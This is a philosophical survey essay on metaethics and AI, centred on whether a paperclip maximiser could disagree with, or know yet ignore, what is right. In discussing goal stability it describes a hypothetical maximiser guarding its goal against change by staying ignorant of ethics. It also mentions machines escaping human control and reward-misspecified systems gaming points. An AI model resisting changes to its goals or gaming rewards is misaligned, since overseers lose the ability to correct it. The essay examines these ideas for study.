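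*The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) describes a property called ought+. You ought+ to do whatever you ought to do, except when that is helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it doesn't interfere with anyone's deliberation, so showing that there are other properties similar to "ought" would not be enough for Eklund's purposes. He was replying to the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who had imagined that every consistent ethical theory is true of something, so that besides goodness and obligation there are "shgoodness" and "shobligation". Clarke-Doane compared this with the view that every consistent theory of sets is true of some set-like objects. On that view, mathematicians can stop asking which theory is the true one. But someone deciding whether to tell a useful lie still has to decide, even if she knows that she ought not to and that she "shought"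 to.

The blunt realist reply, which Eklund calls dismissive, is that of course it matters what I ought to do, however many other properties acts may have. This seems unanswerable from the humane agent's position, and it doesn't rely on the theory of reference. The maximisers can say that of course it matters* what they ought* to do, but the realist need not be impressed that they can produce a matching sentence. A society that believed everything in its almanac could call its beliefs "true*", meaning that they agreed with the almanac, but astronomers would not conclude that truth* had the same standing as truth.

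This comparison helps the realist only up to a point. People who trust a bad almanac will miss the next eclipse, whereas the maximisers in Eklund's story make no false predictions and have as many true beliefs about ought* as we have about ought. The realist still has to say that the maximisers are missing something, namely what they ought to do. But they could know even this, since they can learn our word "ought" without letting it guide what they do.

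One could instead say that only our "ought" refers to a genuinely normative property. Eklund answers that their "ought" refers to a genuinely normative* one. McPherson, who has some sympathy with ardent realism, points out that this central step in the book takes up a single paragraph. He has since defended a version of the realist's position himself. *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* argues that the ardent realist can meet Eklund's leading challenge without any special theory of how words refer. Another review of the book, also called *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), suggests that realists should focus less on the practical role of normative concepts and more on how normativity presents itself to us in thought, as having inherent authority to guide us.

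Lau (2024), in *How to choose normative concepts*, separates two questions that ardent realists tend to conflate. The theoretical question is which concepts are privileged. According to Lau, the realist's best hope of answering it is a real definition of privilege, one that says what privilege consists in, as chemistry does for water. The practical question is which concepts to choose once we know which are privileged. Lau thinks the realist faces a new dilemma over this second question even after answering the first, but sees no decisive argument against ardent realism. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, is less sympathetic to the usual replies, which he thinks either raise the same problem again or leave open whether to consult normative properties at all.

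Eklund thinks the ardent realist's most promising option is to deny that ought* is possible, which means returning to something like Wedgwood's theory. Hare's later work shows how a role might determine a referent. He argued that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply in the same way to everyone in a similar situation and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features alone. If the derivation worked, that form of consequentialism would determine whether any judgement with that role was correct, including a maximiser's.

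But an argument like Hare's could only work if the role is quite specific, and the more specific it is, the easier it is to imagine agents who use concepts with slightly different roles to decide what to do. Eklund calls this the embarrassment of riches. These agents' concepts would not strictly be rivals to ours, since the roles differ, but they would still lead to different actions.

Camil Golub (2022) offers realists a way to resist. If the foreign concepts don't compete with ours, they are irrelevant. If they do, we can argue in the ordinary way that our claims are true and the rival claims are false. In the case of the iron, the humane agent could make many arguments about patients and paperclips. Eklund replies that Golub still has to explain why the rival claims would be false. If the explanation is that the role of "ought" determines its referent, the same difficulties return.

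The wired maximiser is a simple example of Eklund's exotic agent. It has no concept with the role of "ought", so even a proof that this role gives every "ought" the same referent would not change its beliefs about the iron. Its designers could install such a concept, and it might then be wrong about what ought to be done with the iron.

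## Can two agents disagree without meaning the same thing by "right"?

Even if the maximiser has no concept like "ought", it and the humane agent both want the same iron. Several philosophers think such a clash can be a disagreement even if no word refers to the same thing for both sides. They reject Yudkowsky's condition that the parties must be talking about the same thing, or at least his reading of it as a condition about reference.

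### Disagreement in attitude

Suppose one friend says "Let's go to the cinema" and the other says "No, let's go to the symphony". Neither has said anything true or false, yet they disagree about what to do. C. L. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest" in the 1930s and later "disagreement in attitude", and he thought moral disagreements were of the same kind. According to Dreier's *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (2009), Stevenson paraphrased "This is good" as roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". The first half only reports the speaker's approval, but the second is a demand that a listener who disapproves can't meet without changing her attitude.

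Views of this kind are forms of expressivism, which holds that moral statements primarily express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. For an expressivist, the humane agent's approval of the hospital can conflict with the maximiser's approval of paperclips, whatever their words refer to.

### Pairs of worlds and plans

Allan Gibbard modelled the idea formally in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On his view, to judge that Antony ought to give battle is to plan to give battle if one were in Antony's circumstances. The speaker expresses this plan rather than reporting that she has it, just as someone who says it is raining expresses a belief about the weather and isn't describing her own mind.

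Gibbard models a judgement as the set of pairs it leaves open, where each pair combines a possible world with a "hyperplan". A possible world is one complete way things could be, and a hyperplan is a plan that covers every possible circumstance. Someone with a complete view of the facts and of what to do would accept exactly one pair, but real people are undecided about most things, so their judgements leave many pairs open. "Mars is red" leaves open every pair whose world has a red Mars, whatever the hyperplan. Two judgements disagree if no pair belongs to both, because anyone who accepted both would have ruled out every combination of facts and plans.

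Suppose the only fact in doubt about the iron is whether the pile weighs 100 tonnes or 90, and there are only two plans for it. This leaves four pairs of weight and plan.

| | Plan: make a hospital | Plan: make paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| **World: 100 tonnes** | A | B |
| **World: 90 tonnes** | C | D |

"The pile weighs 100 tonnes" is the set {A, B}, "The iron ought to become a hospital" is {A, C}, and "The iron ought to become paperclips" is {B, D}. Someone can accept the first two claims together because both sets contain A. The last two sets have no member in common, so someone who accepts one claim disagrees with anyone who accepts the other. The humane agent and the maximiser have both weighed the iron, so the humane agent's whole view is {A} and the maximiser's is {B}. A surveyor who favours the hospital but misread the scales has the view {C}. She disagrees with the humane agent about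 the weight, and with the maximiser about both the weight and what to do.

In this model, disagreement also differs from competition. A hyperplan covers circumstances that include everything about the person in them, even her moods. The humane agent therefore plans to build the hospital even for the case in which it is the maximiser, loves paperclips and finds 100 tonnes of iron. The maximiser plans to make paperclips even for the case in which it is the humane agent. By contrast, two hospital boards with identical values, each wanting the same iron for its own site, can share a plan for being the first board and a plan for being the second, so they compete for the iron without disagreeing about what either should do.

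People can also disagree without competing. In one of Dreier's cases, two people have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. One thinks that people ought to endure pain without drugs, and the other thinks that people ought to take the medicine. They disagree, but their aims are compatible, and they would compete for the pill only if they agreed that each should take it. Dreier uses this case against Paul Horwich's suggestion that two beliefs conflict because they tend to lead people to clashing decisions.

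### Does the model explain disagreement?

Dreier mainly objects that sets with no common member don't explain why two states of mind disagree. One could model "nearby" similarly, using pairs of a world and a location. Someone in Canberra who thinks "Sydney is nearby" and someone in Boston who thinks "Sydney is not nearby" would then accept sets with no pair in common, but they obviously don't disagree. An expressivist therefore needs something besides the sets to explain why differing in plan is disagreement when differing in location isn't.

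Judgements of permissibility show the same gap. Suppose a neighbour has thought about the iron and concluded that either use would be fine. She disagrees with both agents, since each thinks its own use is required. Representing her by the set {A, B} would fail to distinguish her from somebody who hasn't decided what to do, whom that set already represents. The neighbour would have to change her mind to settle on the hospital, while an undecided person would only have to make up hers. The expressivist could say that the neighbour is in the state of disagreeing with anyone who thinks the hospital is required. But this uses disagreement to identify her state of mind, when states of mind were supposed to explain disagreement.

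Dreier tentatively suggests starting from preferences. A person can coherently want to give a speech and dread giving it, but she can't coherently prefer the speech to silence and silence to the speech. He proposes that you disagree with another person's attitude if you couldn't add it to your own without changing your mind about something. The neighbour's state would then be indifference, which isn't the same as being undecided. On this test the humane agent and the maximiser disagree, since neither could adopt the other's preference about the iron while keeping its own.

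The test may count too many cases as disagreement. A diner who prefers soup to salad can't add a preference for salad over soup without changing her mind, yet two diners who order different starters don't ordinarily disagree about anything. One could reply that each diner's preference is only about her own starter, so the two preferences are compatible. The maximiser's preference, however, is about what happens to all the iron, including any that the humane agent holds.

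### Arguing about how to use a word

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) look for the disagreement in what speakers are trying to do with their words. They reject the inference that two speakers who really disagree must mean the same thing, which Hare made about his missionary and Horgan and Timmons made about Moral Twin Earth. In ordinary conversation, people can disagree even when the sentences they utter are both true. Suppose one person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another says, "No, there are two." On a familiar account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

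In that example the words mean the same thing to both speakers. In another, Oscar and Callie are cooking chilli, and he says it is spicy while she says it isn't, although they agree about how it tastes. Plunkett and Sundell think that each is using "spicy" with a different threshold and pressing the other to adopt it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which speakers argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways, usually without saying that this is what they are arguing about. The dispute matters to the cooks because people stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy. Similarly, callers to a sports radio programme argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the century's great athletes. They knew his record, and probably cared about whether a horse deserves that kind of honour.

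Plunkett and Sundell apply this to Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that by "morally right" Bob, an Earthling, means something like "maximising overall utility", while Chris, a Twin Earther, means "in accord with Kant's Categorical Imperative". When they argue about lying to make people happy, both may say something true. But each thinks his own concept should guide how people treat one another and what they hold each other responsible for, and they disagreed about this even before they met. Plunkett and Sundell add in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that we can show that the inference from disagreement to shared meaning needs further argument without proving such an analysis correct.

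A maximiser might have a stake in such a negotiation. If humans usually hand over iron for any purpose they call "right", it would gain a great deal by persuading them to broaden the definition to include making paperclips. But it would care about the word only as a way to get iron. It would have no reason to care what anybody called its plan if humans allocated iron by lottery, or if it were alone with the 100 tonnes.

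Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are metalinguistic, but thinks Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on its existing social role. The maximiser on the committee shows why this might matter. Humans use "right" to decide who gets iron, which explains why the maximiser wants to control the word but is no reason to think the word ought to cover paperclips.

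A further problem is that when the two sides disagree about how we *should* use "right", they may also mean different things by "should". Eklund's difficulty about which concept we ought to use then returns, and a second negotiation, over "should", wouldn't remove it. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that their analysis is harder to apply to the most basic normative words, and they allow that a disagreement can consist in accepting incompatible plans. This seems the better answer for the maximiser, but then the clash of plans makes it a disagreement, and the dispute over the word adds little. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, goes further and argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.

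### Disagreeing in belief with different words

Other philosophers agree that the parties have conflicting beliefs but deny that this requires their words to have the same meaning. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, distinguishes what a phrase refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. Suppose you say at a party that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. You mean Phil, whose martini glass contains water, and the only man with a real martini is standing behind him. I reply that Phil isn't that tall. We disagree about Phil's height, although your phrase refers to the other man. Geirsson concludes that disagreement requires successful communication, not shared meaning. Similarly, a visitor to Putnam's Twin Earth can use her own word "water" to refer to the XYZ there, and argue with her hosts about whether it is killing their salmon.

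Geirsson thinks that a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could likewise decide to use "right" for whatever property the locals use it for, and then disagree with them about which acts have it. This is possible, but Horgan and Timmons described a different disagreement. Their visitor insists that saving lives is right as *she* means it, even after she learns what regulates the locals' use of the word. If she instead used "right" for the locals' property, she might have to give up that claim.

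If the maximiser used "right" as humans do, it would agree that the hospital is right. Geirsson's distinction gives the two agents a subject to discuss, but it does not show that they disagree about the iron.

Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that two parties can disagree without either adopting the other's reference. They defend analytic naturalism, on which a moral word refers to whatever best fits its role in a community's moral thinking. Two communities with different moral theories may therefore mean different things by "obligatory". But they distinguish a dispute, which is an exchange of words, from a disagreement, which is a conflict between beliefs. For example, Kano tells Sonya that it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". Kano and Sonya have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because he thinks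 one may torture anything that can speak, she thinks one may not torture anything conscious, and some beings are both.

Suppose Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says that it isn't. Each statement is true in the speaker's own language. But each speaker's theory connects "obligatory" with especially weighty reasons that don't depend on self-interest, so Sonya believes that there are usually such reasons to give to charity, and Kano believes that there aren't. At least one of these beliefs is false, even though both statements are true.

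Two agents can disagree without meaning the same thing by "right" only if their theories have similar roles in their communities. If the people of Kano's world called an action "right" only when it raised the heart rate, and said that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss, Elliott and Isserow would be inclined to think they were just talking about exercise. A maximiser whose label records how many paperclips a plan will yield looks similar, and it has no theory that competes with anyone's moral theory.

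A maximiser is a better candidate if it also asks what it has most reason to do and concludes that it should make paperclips. If it means by "reason" what the humane agent means, their beliefs about the iron contradict each other. If it means something else, the same problem arises for "reason" as for "right". Elliott and Isserow anticipate such a problem and reply that two similar normative theories, applied to different acts, will probably make inconsistent demands on the non-normative world, for instance about how people feel and behave. That is plausible for Sonya and Kano. But the humane agent and the maximiser agree about every non-normative fact, so it is hard to see which such claim one would accept and the other reject.

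### Agents with nothing to say to each other

Yudkowsky objects to calling a clash of aims a "disagreement" because the word would then cover agents who have nothing to say to each other, such as his paperclip maximiser and pencil maximiser. Each could explain its plan in full and the other would understand it perfectly, but neither would have any reason to keep talking except to make threats or strike a deal.

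The two agents may disagree even if neither can persuade the other. Dreier mentions philosophers who argue over whether human beings are three-dimensional or four-dimensional, and people who argue about what would have happened if Al Gore had become president. Each side may know in advance that neither will change its mind, yet it makes sense to say that they disagree. He contrasts this with an invented game in which a player with a headache says, "It is throbby in here," and a player without one denies it. The players could follow all the rules of challenge and reply, but they would have nothing to disagree about, because both know that one has a headache and the other doesn't.

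Yudkowsky thinks the two maximisers are like the headache players, since both know which plan yields more paperclips and which yields more pencils. The expressivist can reply that one person's headache doesn't exclude another person's comfort, whereas the plans in our example are for the same world and the same pile of iron. The humane agent can't accept the maximiser's plan without giving up its own, so it has to reject that plan, and the maximiser has to reject the hospital. Neither can treat the other's view as true from where the other stands, as a person in Boston can when someone in Canberra says that Sydney is nearby.

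A heater and an air conditioner in the same room also work against each other, but nobody would say they disagree. The expressivist can answer that, unlike planners, these machines don't consider and reject each other's settings. This answer covers a maximiser that weighs the hospital against the paperclips and rejects the hospital. The comparison with the air conditioner is harder to reject for a maximiser that simply carries out whichever plan scores highest.

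The expressivist can therefore reasonably call this clash of plans a disagreement, but that does little to undermine Yudkowsky's claim. He denied that the two agents hold contradictory beliefs about a common subject, and a clash of plans doesn't show that they do. Expressivists can also allow the humane agent to call the maximiser's judgement *false*. But on their theory, doing so only rejects the maximiser's plan again in different words, and the maximiser can equally call the humane agent's judgement false.

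### What could end the disagreement?

Stevenson's two friends may stop arguing when they learn that the symphony is sold out, because each friend's attitude depends on beliefs, such as the belief that they can go to the concert. The maximiser's preference for paperclips as such doesn't depend on any belief about hospitals or patients. It also can't be shamed out of that preference. Dreier finds no convincing account in Stevenson of how one adult's approval could change another's moral outlook, and thinks Stevenson's best attempt was the example of a parent telling a child, "We do not approve of lying." A child often wants to please its parents, but the maximiser would want the humane agent's approval only if it led to more paperclips.

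In Gibbard's model, evidence can eliminate rows of the table but not columns. Weighing the iron again would correct the surveyor but would not resolve the disagreement between A and B. If the maximiser's plans were incoherent, it would have to revise something, but nothing in its description suggests that they are. Even losing the iron at sea would not end the disagreement, because a hyperplan covers circumstances that never arise, and the two would still have opposite plans for what to do if they found such a pile. A bargain over the iron would stop them fighting, but on this view only a change of plan could end the disagreement.

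A metalinguistic negotiation is much easier to end. The two agents could agree to use "right" for what humane values favour and "clippy" for what yields the most paperclips. They would then have no reason to argue about either word, though both would still want the iron. On Geirsson's account, any remaining disagreement would be about which acts have the property they both use "right" to refer to, and they could in principle settle it by finding out.

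Only Elliott and Isserow's account allows an argument to end the disagreement over the iron by correcting a false belief. If the maximiser believes it has most reason to make paperclips, and means by "reason" what we mean, someone might show it that the 20,000 patients a year give it a stronger reason than the paperclips do. It would then have changed its mind about the iron, though it might still want the paperclips.

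## Could the maximiser know what is right and remain unmoved?

Suppose that "right" refers to the same thing for both agents, and that the maximiser correctly says it would be right to build the hospital but keeps making wire for paperclips. Whether such an agent is possible depends on how moral knowledge connects to motives.

### Two kinds of internalism

Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes this link as necessary, so that anyone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong must have at least a minimal motive not to steal. Externalists deny this. They can say that moral judgements move most people because most people want to do what is right, and that someone without this desire could make the same judgements without being motivated by them.

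Philosophers are divided over internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% externalism. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. The maximiser is not psychologically normal by human standards, and philosophers dispute whether an agent that ignores what is right is irrational.

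Dung reports an argument by Olle Häggström that if there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and moral judgements necessarily motivate (internalism), then a superintelligence would necessarily have a motive to act morally. Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, even in its unconditional form. Internalists know that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and not care about any of it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. When she says "ought", she may mean only what other people call obligatory. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that learning ethics will give anybody a motive.

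Guaranteeing that the maximiser builds the hospital would require a stronger view. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses the name "universalist moral internalism" for the view that knowing what is right must, by the definition of rightness, motivate any being. The views have different implications for a maximiser that gives the correct answer about the iron but has no motive to act on it.

| View | What it says about the unmoved maximiser |
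|---|---|
| Externalism | It may know what is right and not care |
| Conditional internalism | It may sincerely judge that the hospital is right, if it fails the condition |
| Unconditional internalism | It isn't making a genuine moral judgement |
| Universalist moral internalism | It doesn't know what is right |

The last two rows look alike, and a universalist could defend the view as Dung describes, by refusing to call the maximiser's state knowledge. But Arbital points out that the maximiser could predict with extreme accuracy everything that humans will say and think about right and wrong, and its supposed lack of understanding would never lead to a mistaken prediction. We could then learn nothing from the universalist's claim about what happens to the iron.

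A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about the demand that a valid moral argument must persuade everyone, so the demand fails its own test. This is an objection to keeping the demand and concluding that there are no valid moral arguments because none persuades the maximiser. Arbital recommends giving up universalist moral internalism and classes Yudkowsky's own theory as externalist.

### The orthogonality thesis

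The usual reason for thinking the maximiser is possible is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple mind couldn't hold very complicated goals and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

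Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. If Hume was right, the maximiser can believe that building the hospital is right and have no motive to build it. Bostrom argues that even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might also contain nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

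These replies all protect the orthogonality thesis, but they don't all allow for a maximiser that knows what is right and remains unmoved. A maximiser with an overriding desire for paperclips would still feel some pull towards the hospital. One that lacked the faculty for comprehending moral facts would be unmoved because it was ignorant. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if nobody could know what is right and be wholly indifferent to it. Hume's theory, like any other form of externalism, does make such indifference possible.

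Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or defective, because the only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal. Some goals are too difficult, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do whatever the reward. Making paperclips is easy by comparison. The strong form would be false if a maximiser had to be slightly stupid in order not to notice that paperclips are pointless.

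One argument for the thesis appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Human minds are a tiny fraction of these. The argument is useful against the assumption that an AI will resemble a strange kind of person, but Arbital admits that it would apply equally to any other property of minds. One could use it to argue that some mind is a brilliant engineer and can't add. Counting minds doesn't show that intelligence and indifference to morality can go together, which is what the thesis needs.

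A better argument imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. The iron would then be worth about 100 trillion dollars, and people would have no special difficulty working out how to turn it into paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, search for a plan that produced a great many, and still remember to eat. A maximiser asks the same questions without being paid, so it could be at least as good at answering them. Armstrong notes that anyone who thinks an intelligent machine couldn't have a particular goal must also think that a human society couldn't design such a machine, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that a highly motivated society couldn't achieve the goal itself.

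This shows that being good at making paperclips doesn't require caring about what is right. But people working for the aliens would have ordinary human reasons for wanting the money, so the example leaves open whether a mind that wanted only paperclips might change its goal after reflecting on it. The argument from goal stability is supposed to rule this out. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he doesn't want murders now, and the maximiser would refuse to become an agent that wants hospitals for the same kind of reason. Bostrom allows for exceptions here too, such as an agent whose goals others can inspect, which might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises if this were the only way to get a profitable deal.

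The argument from goal stability covers only changes that an agent chooses. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates by itself will say that the maximiser doesn't choose this change, because it learns that building the hospital is right and then finds that it wants to build it. Likewise, Gandhi's good judgement wouldn't protect him if the drug were in his drinking water. If the maximiser expected ethics to affect it in this way, it would have a reason to protect its goal by staying ignorant of the subject, perhaps by having a separate system study moral philosophy and report only how humans were likely to behave. So the argument makes it likely that a maximiser would try to keep its goal, but it doesn't show that moral knowledge wouldn't change that goal.

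### Two readings of the maximiser

Arbital describes two ways to understand a paperclip maximiser. On the first, it has a rival system of values, in which ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips plays the role that "better" and "worse" play in human thinking. On the second, it only answers factual questions, such as how many paperclips will exist if it sends the iron to the wire mill. It then carries out the plan it predicts will produce the most paperclips, without ranking anything as better or worse.

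Arbital denies on both readings that the maximiser disagrees with humans about values. But on the first reading, people may be tempted to restart the argument by asking why the maximiser can't see that human values are better justified than its own. If it is so intelligent and can't see this, perhaps they aren't better justified. One could reply that the maximiser also has its own standard of justification, but then someone will ask which standard is better.

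On the second reading, the argument can't be restarted, because the maximiser rewrites its own program according to how many paperclips the new code would lead to, not whether the code is justified. Its behaviour is therefore no more evidence about what is right or justified than the height of the tide is. Arbital uses this to show that one can accept the orthogonality thesis without being a moral relativist. Even if the hospital were objectively better, a machine that doesn't choose by what is better would still make paperclips.

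We are supposing that the maximiser does know what is right, and the second reading allows for that. It might work out what is right in order to predict how a jury will vote or what a charity will fund. Its belief about the hospital would then be the same as the humane agent's, as would its beliefs about the patients and the paperclips. For a moral disagreement in belief, one of them would have to reject something that the other accepts about what is right, and there is nothing of this kind to reject. (An expressivist could still call the clash between their plans a disagreement.)

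The second reading describes one possible machine, the wired maximiser discussed above. It doesn't show that every mind clever enough to make 100 million paperclips would work like this, and critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that every such mind would.

### From mathematics to morals

One objection compares morality with mathematics. A machine that could turn the Earth into paperclips would have to know calculus, which people discover by reasoning rather than observation. If there are objective moral truths, the same general ability to reason ought to discover them too. An agent that discovered that hospitals are worth building and paperclips aren't might then build hospitals. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts a version of this argument, giving a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree on moral values if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are. It also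 claims that, in that case, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

The comparison supports the claim that the maximiser would know what is right, which we are already granting, but not the claim that it would act on this knowledge. Knowing that 91 is 7 times 13 doesn't make a gardener want to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles. *Against Coercion* also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. But if people can break moral laws they know, then being a moral agent who knows the law doesn't guarantee obedience.

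Those who think that reason alone can change final goals often use an example from Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses. A man cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday. This seems irrational, although he has made no factual mistake. If reason condemns his indifference to Tuesdays, it might also condemn caring only about paperclips. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says he need not be unintelligent. The man could still plan well, and a maximiser that was irrational in Parfit's sense could still be excellent at making paperclips.

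A commenter on the essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* suggested that the thesis is obviously true in principle, since someone could build a machine to demonstrate it, but that in practice some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier for humans to build than others. Current language models give this some support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that they consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and that this makes them much less prone to exploit badly specified instructions. It warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have only a primitive grasp of morality. But developers train these models to be helpful as well as to understand people, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from understanding. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states orthogonality more cautiously,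 as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including "the objective moral good".

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who worry about the maximiser use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that machines will surpass humans and escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think that each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined to show that AI threatens human existence. Human beings can reflect on their goals. Someone raised by her parents to count grains of sand could come to see that there were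 better things to do. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a generally superintelligent machine from doing the same.

Arbital's answer to arguments of this kind is that a machine able to build structures that capture the energy of a whole star is just as dangerous whether or not we call it "intelligent". This is correct about the danger. But Müller and Cannon can reply that the abilities this requires might include the ability to reflect on goals, and whether they do is more than a question about a word.

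Dung grants that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, and that it might write better papers on ethics than any human, but argues that it would have no motive to change the goal. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. The woman who counts sand may get bored, or have a friend who needs her help. Her example shows that an agent with many values can give up one of them for others. The maximiser has only one final goal, so it has nothing comparable to weigh against paperclips. I think this difference is the best answer to their question. Dung also suggests that humans may not differ from the maximiser in this respect, because their final goals might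 be basic drives, such as the drive for food, which people never revise. This is less convincing, since some people starve themselves to death for a political cause.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection from biology, arguing that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. Evolved intelligence, it claims, is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but it shows only that a learner needs some values to direct its learning, and a desire for paperclips would direct a machine to study alloys and mining law.

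Dung thinks a successful objection would have to show that an agent can't have certain abilities without having certain final goals. Existing AI offers some evidence against such a connection. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward specified by its designers, who can use nearly any reward. When they specify it badly, the system may become very good at something useless, such as moving in circles forever to collect points in a video game. Dung leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also develop regardless of the reward.

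### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to morality, because it would have to learn what its final goal was. Its programmers couldn't settle every question about what to maximise beforehand, such as whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold any paper because all the paper has been turned into clips.

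Petersen calls the resulting problem Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal it already had, but if it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the machine can look for coherence among its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal. He admits that coherence alone probably isn't enough, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

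Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. Software can be copied, split and merged, so there will often be no fact about whether a later machine is the same agent as an earlier one or only a successor with the same goal. A maximiser that treats its successors' goals as continuous with its own should see its predecessors' goals the same way, and its predecessors include its human designers. It would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that it should make useful ones. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from other people's, so it would eventually try to reconcile everybody's. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning. A machine that reasoned this way would presumably give the iron to the hospital.

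The step from successors to predecessors is doubtful. The maximiser cares about its successors because they will make paperclips, but it has no similar reason to adopt its designers' purposes. A son may learn that his parents had him to take over the farm, understand exactly why they wanted this, and still become a dancer.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. (Five independent claims, each 80% likely, would all be true about 33% of the time.) He also concedes that the argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify in advance. Designers might be able to describe one paperclip completely, down to its alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many of those as possible. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

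### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

Peter Railton comes closer to what Dung asks for. In a 2020 paper that Dung quotes, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities, though Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Other writers use psychopaths to support the opposite view, as real examples of people who know what is right and don't care.

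*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas. Some involved physically harming a person, such as by pushing him off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others, while in others the harm was less direct. All three groups approved of the less direct harms more often, and their answers didn't differ significantly (p ≈ 0.81). In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

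The paper's title claims more than this. Fourteen people is a small group, and in four of the dilemmas where harming someone would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often, though answers varied too much for this to be statistically significant. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about choice and not directly about right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) separates the two and reports that psychopathic traits affect only choice. If that is correct, Cima and colleagues asked the question more likely to reveal a difference, yet found no significant one.

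Other researchers have tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a waiter is wrong even if the restaurant allows it, whereas wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only if somebody objects. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three make this distinction reliably, but psychopaths in James Blair's small early sample tended to say that both kinds of offence would be wrong even if permitted. They may have been unable to tell the difference, or trying to make a good impression. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a version in which they had to put each offence in one category or the other, which made it harder to answer just to impress. The more psychopathic prisoners did about as well as the others.

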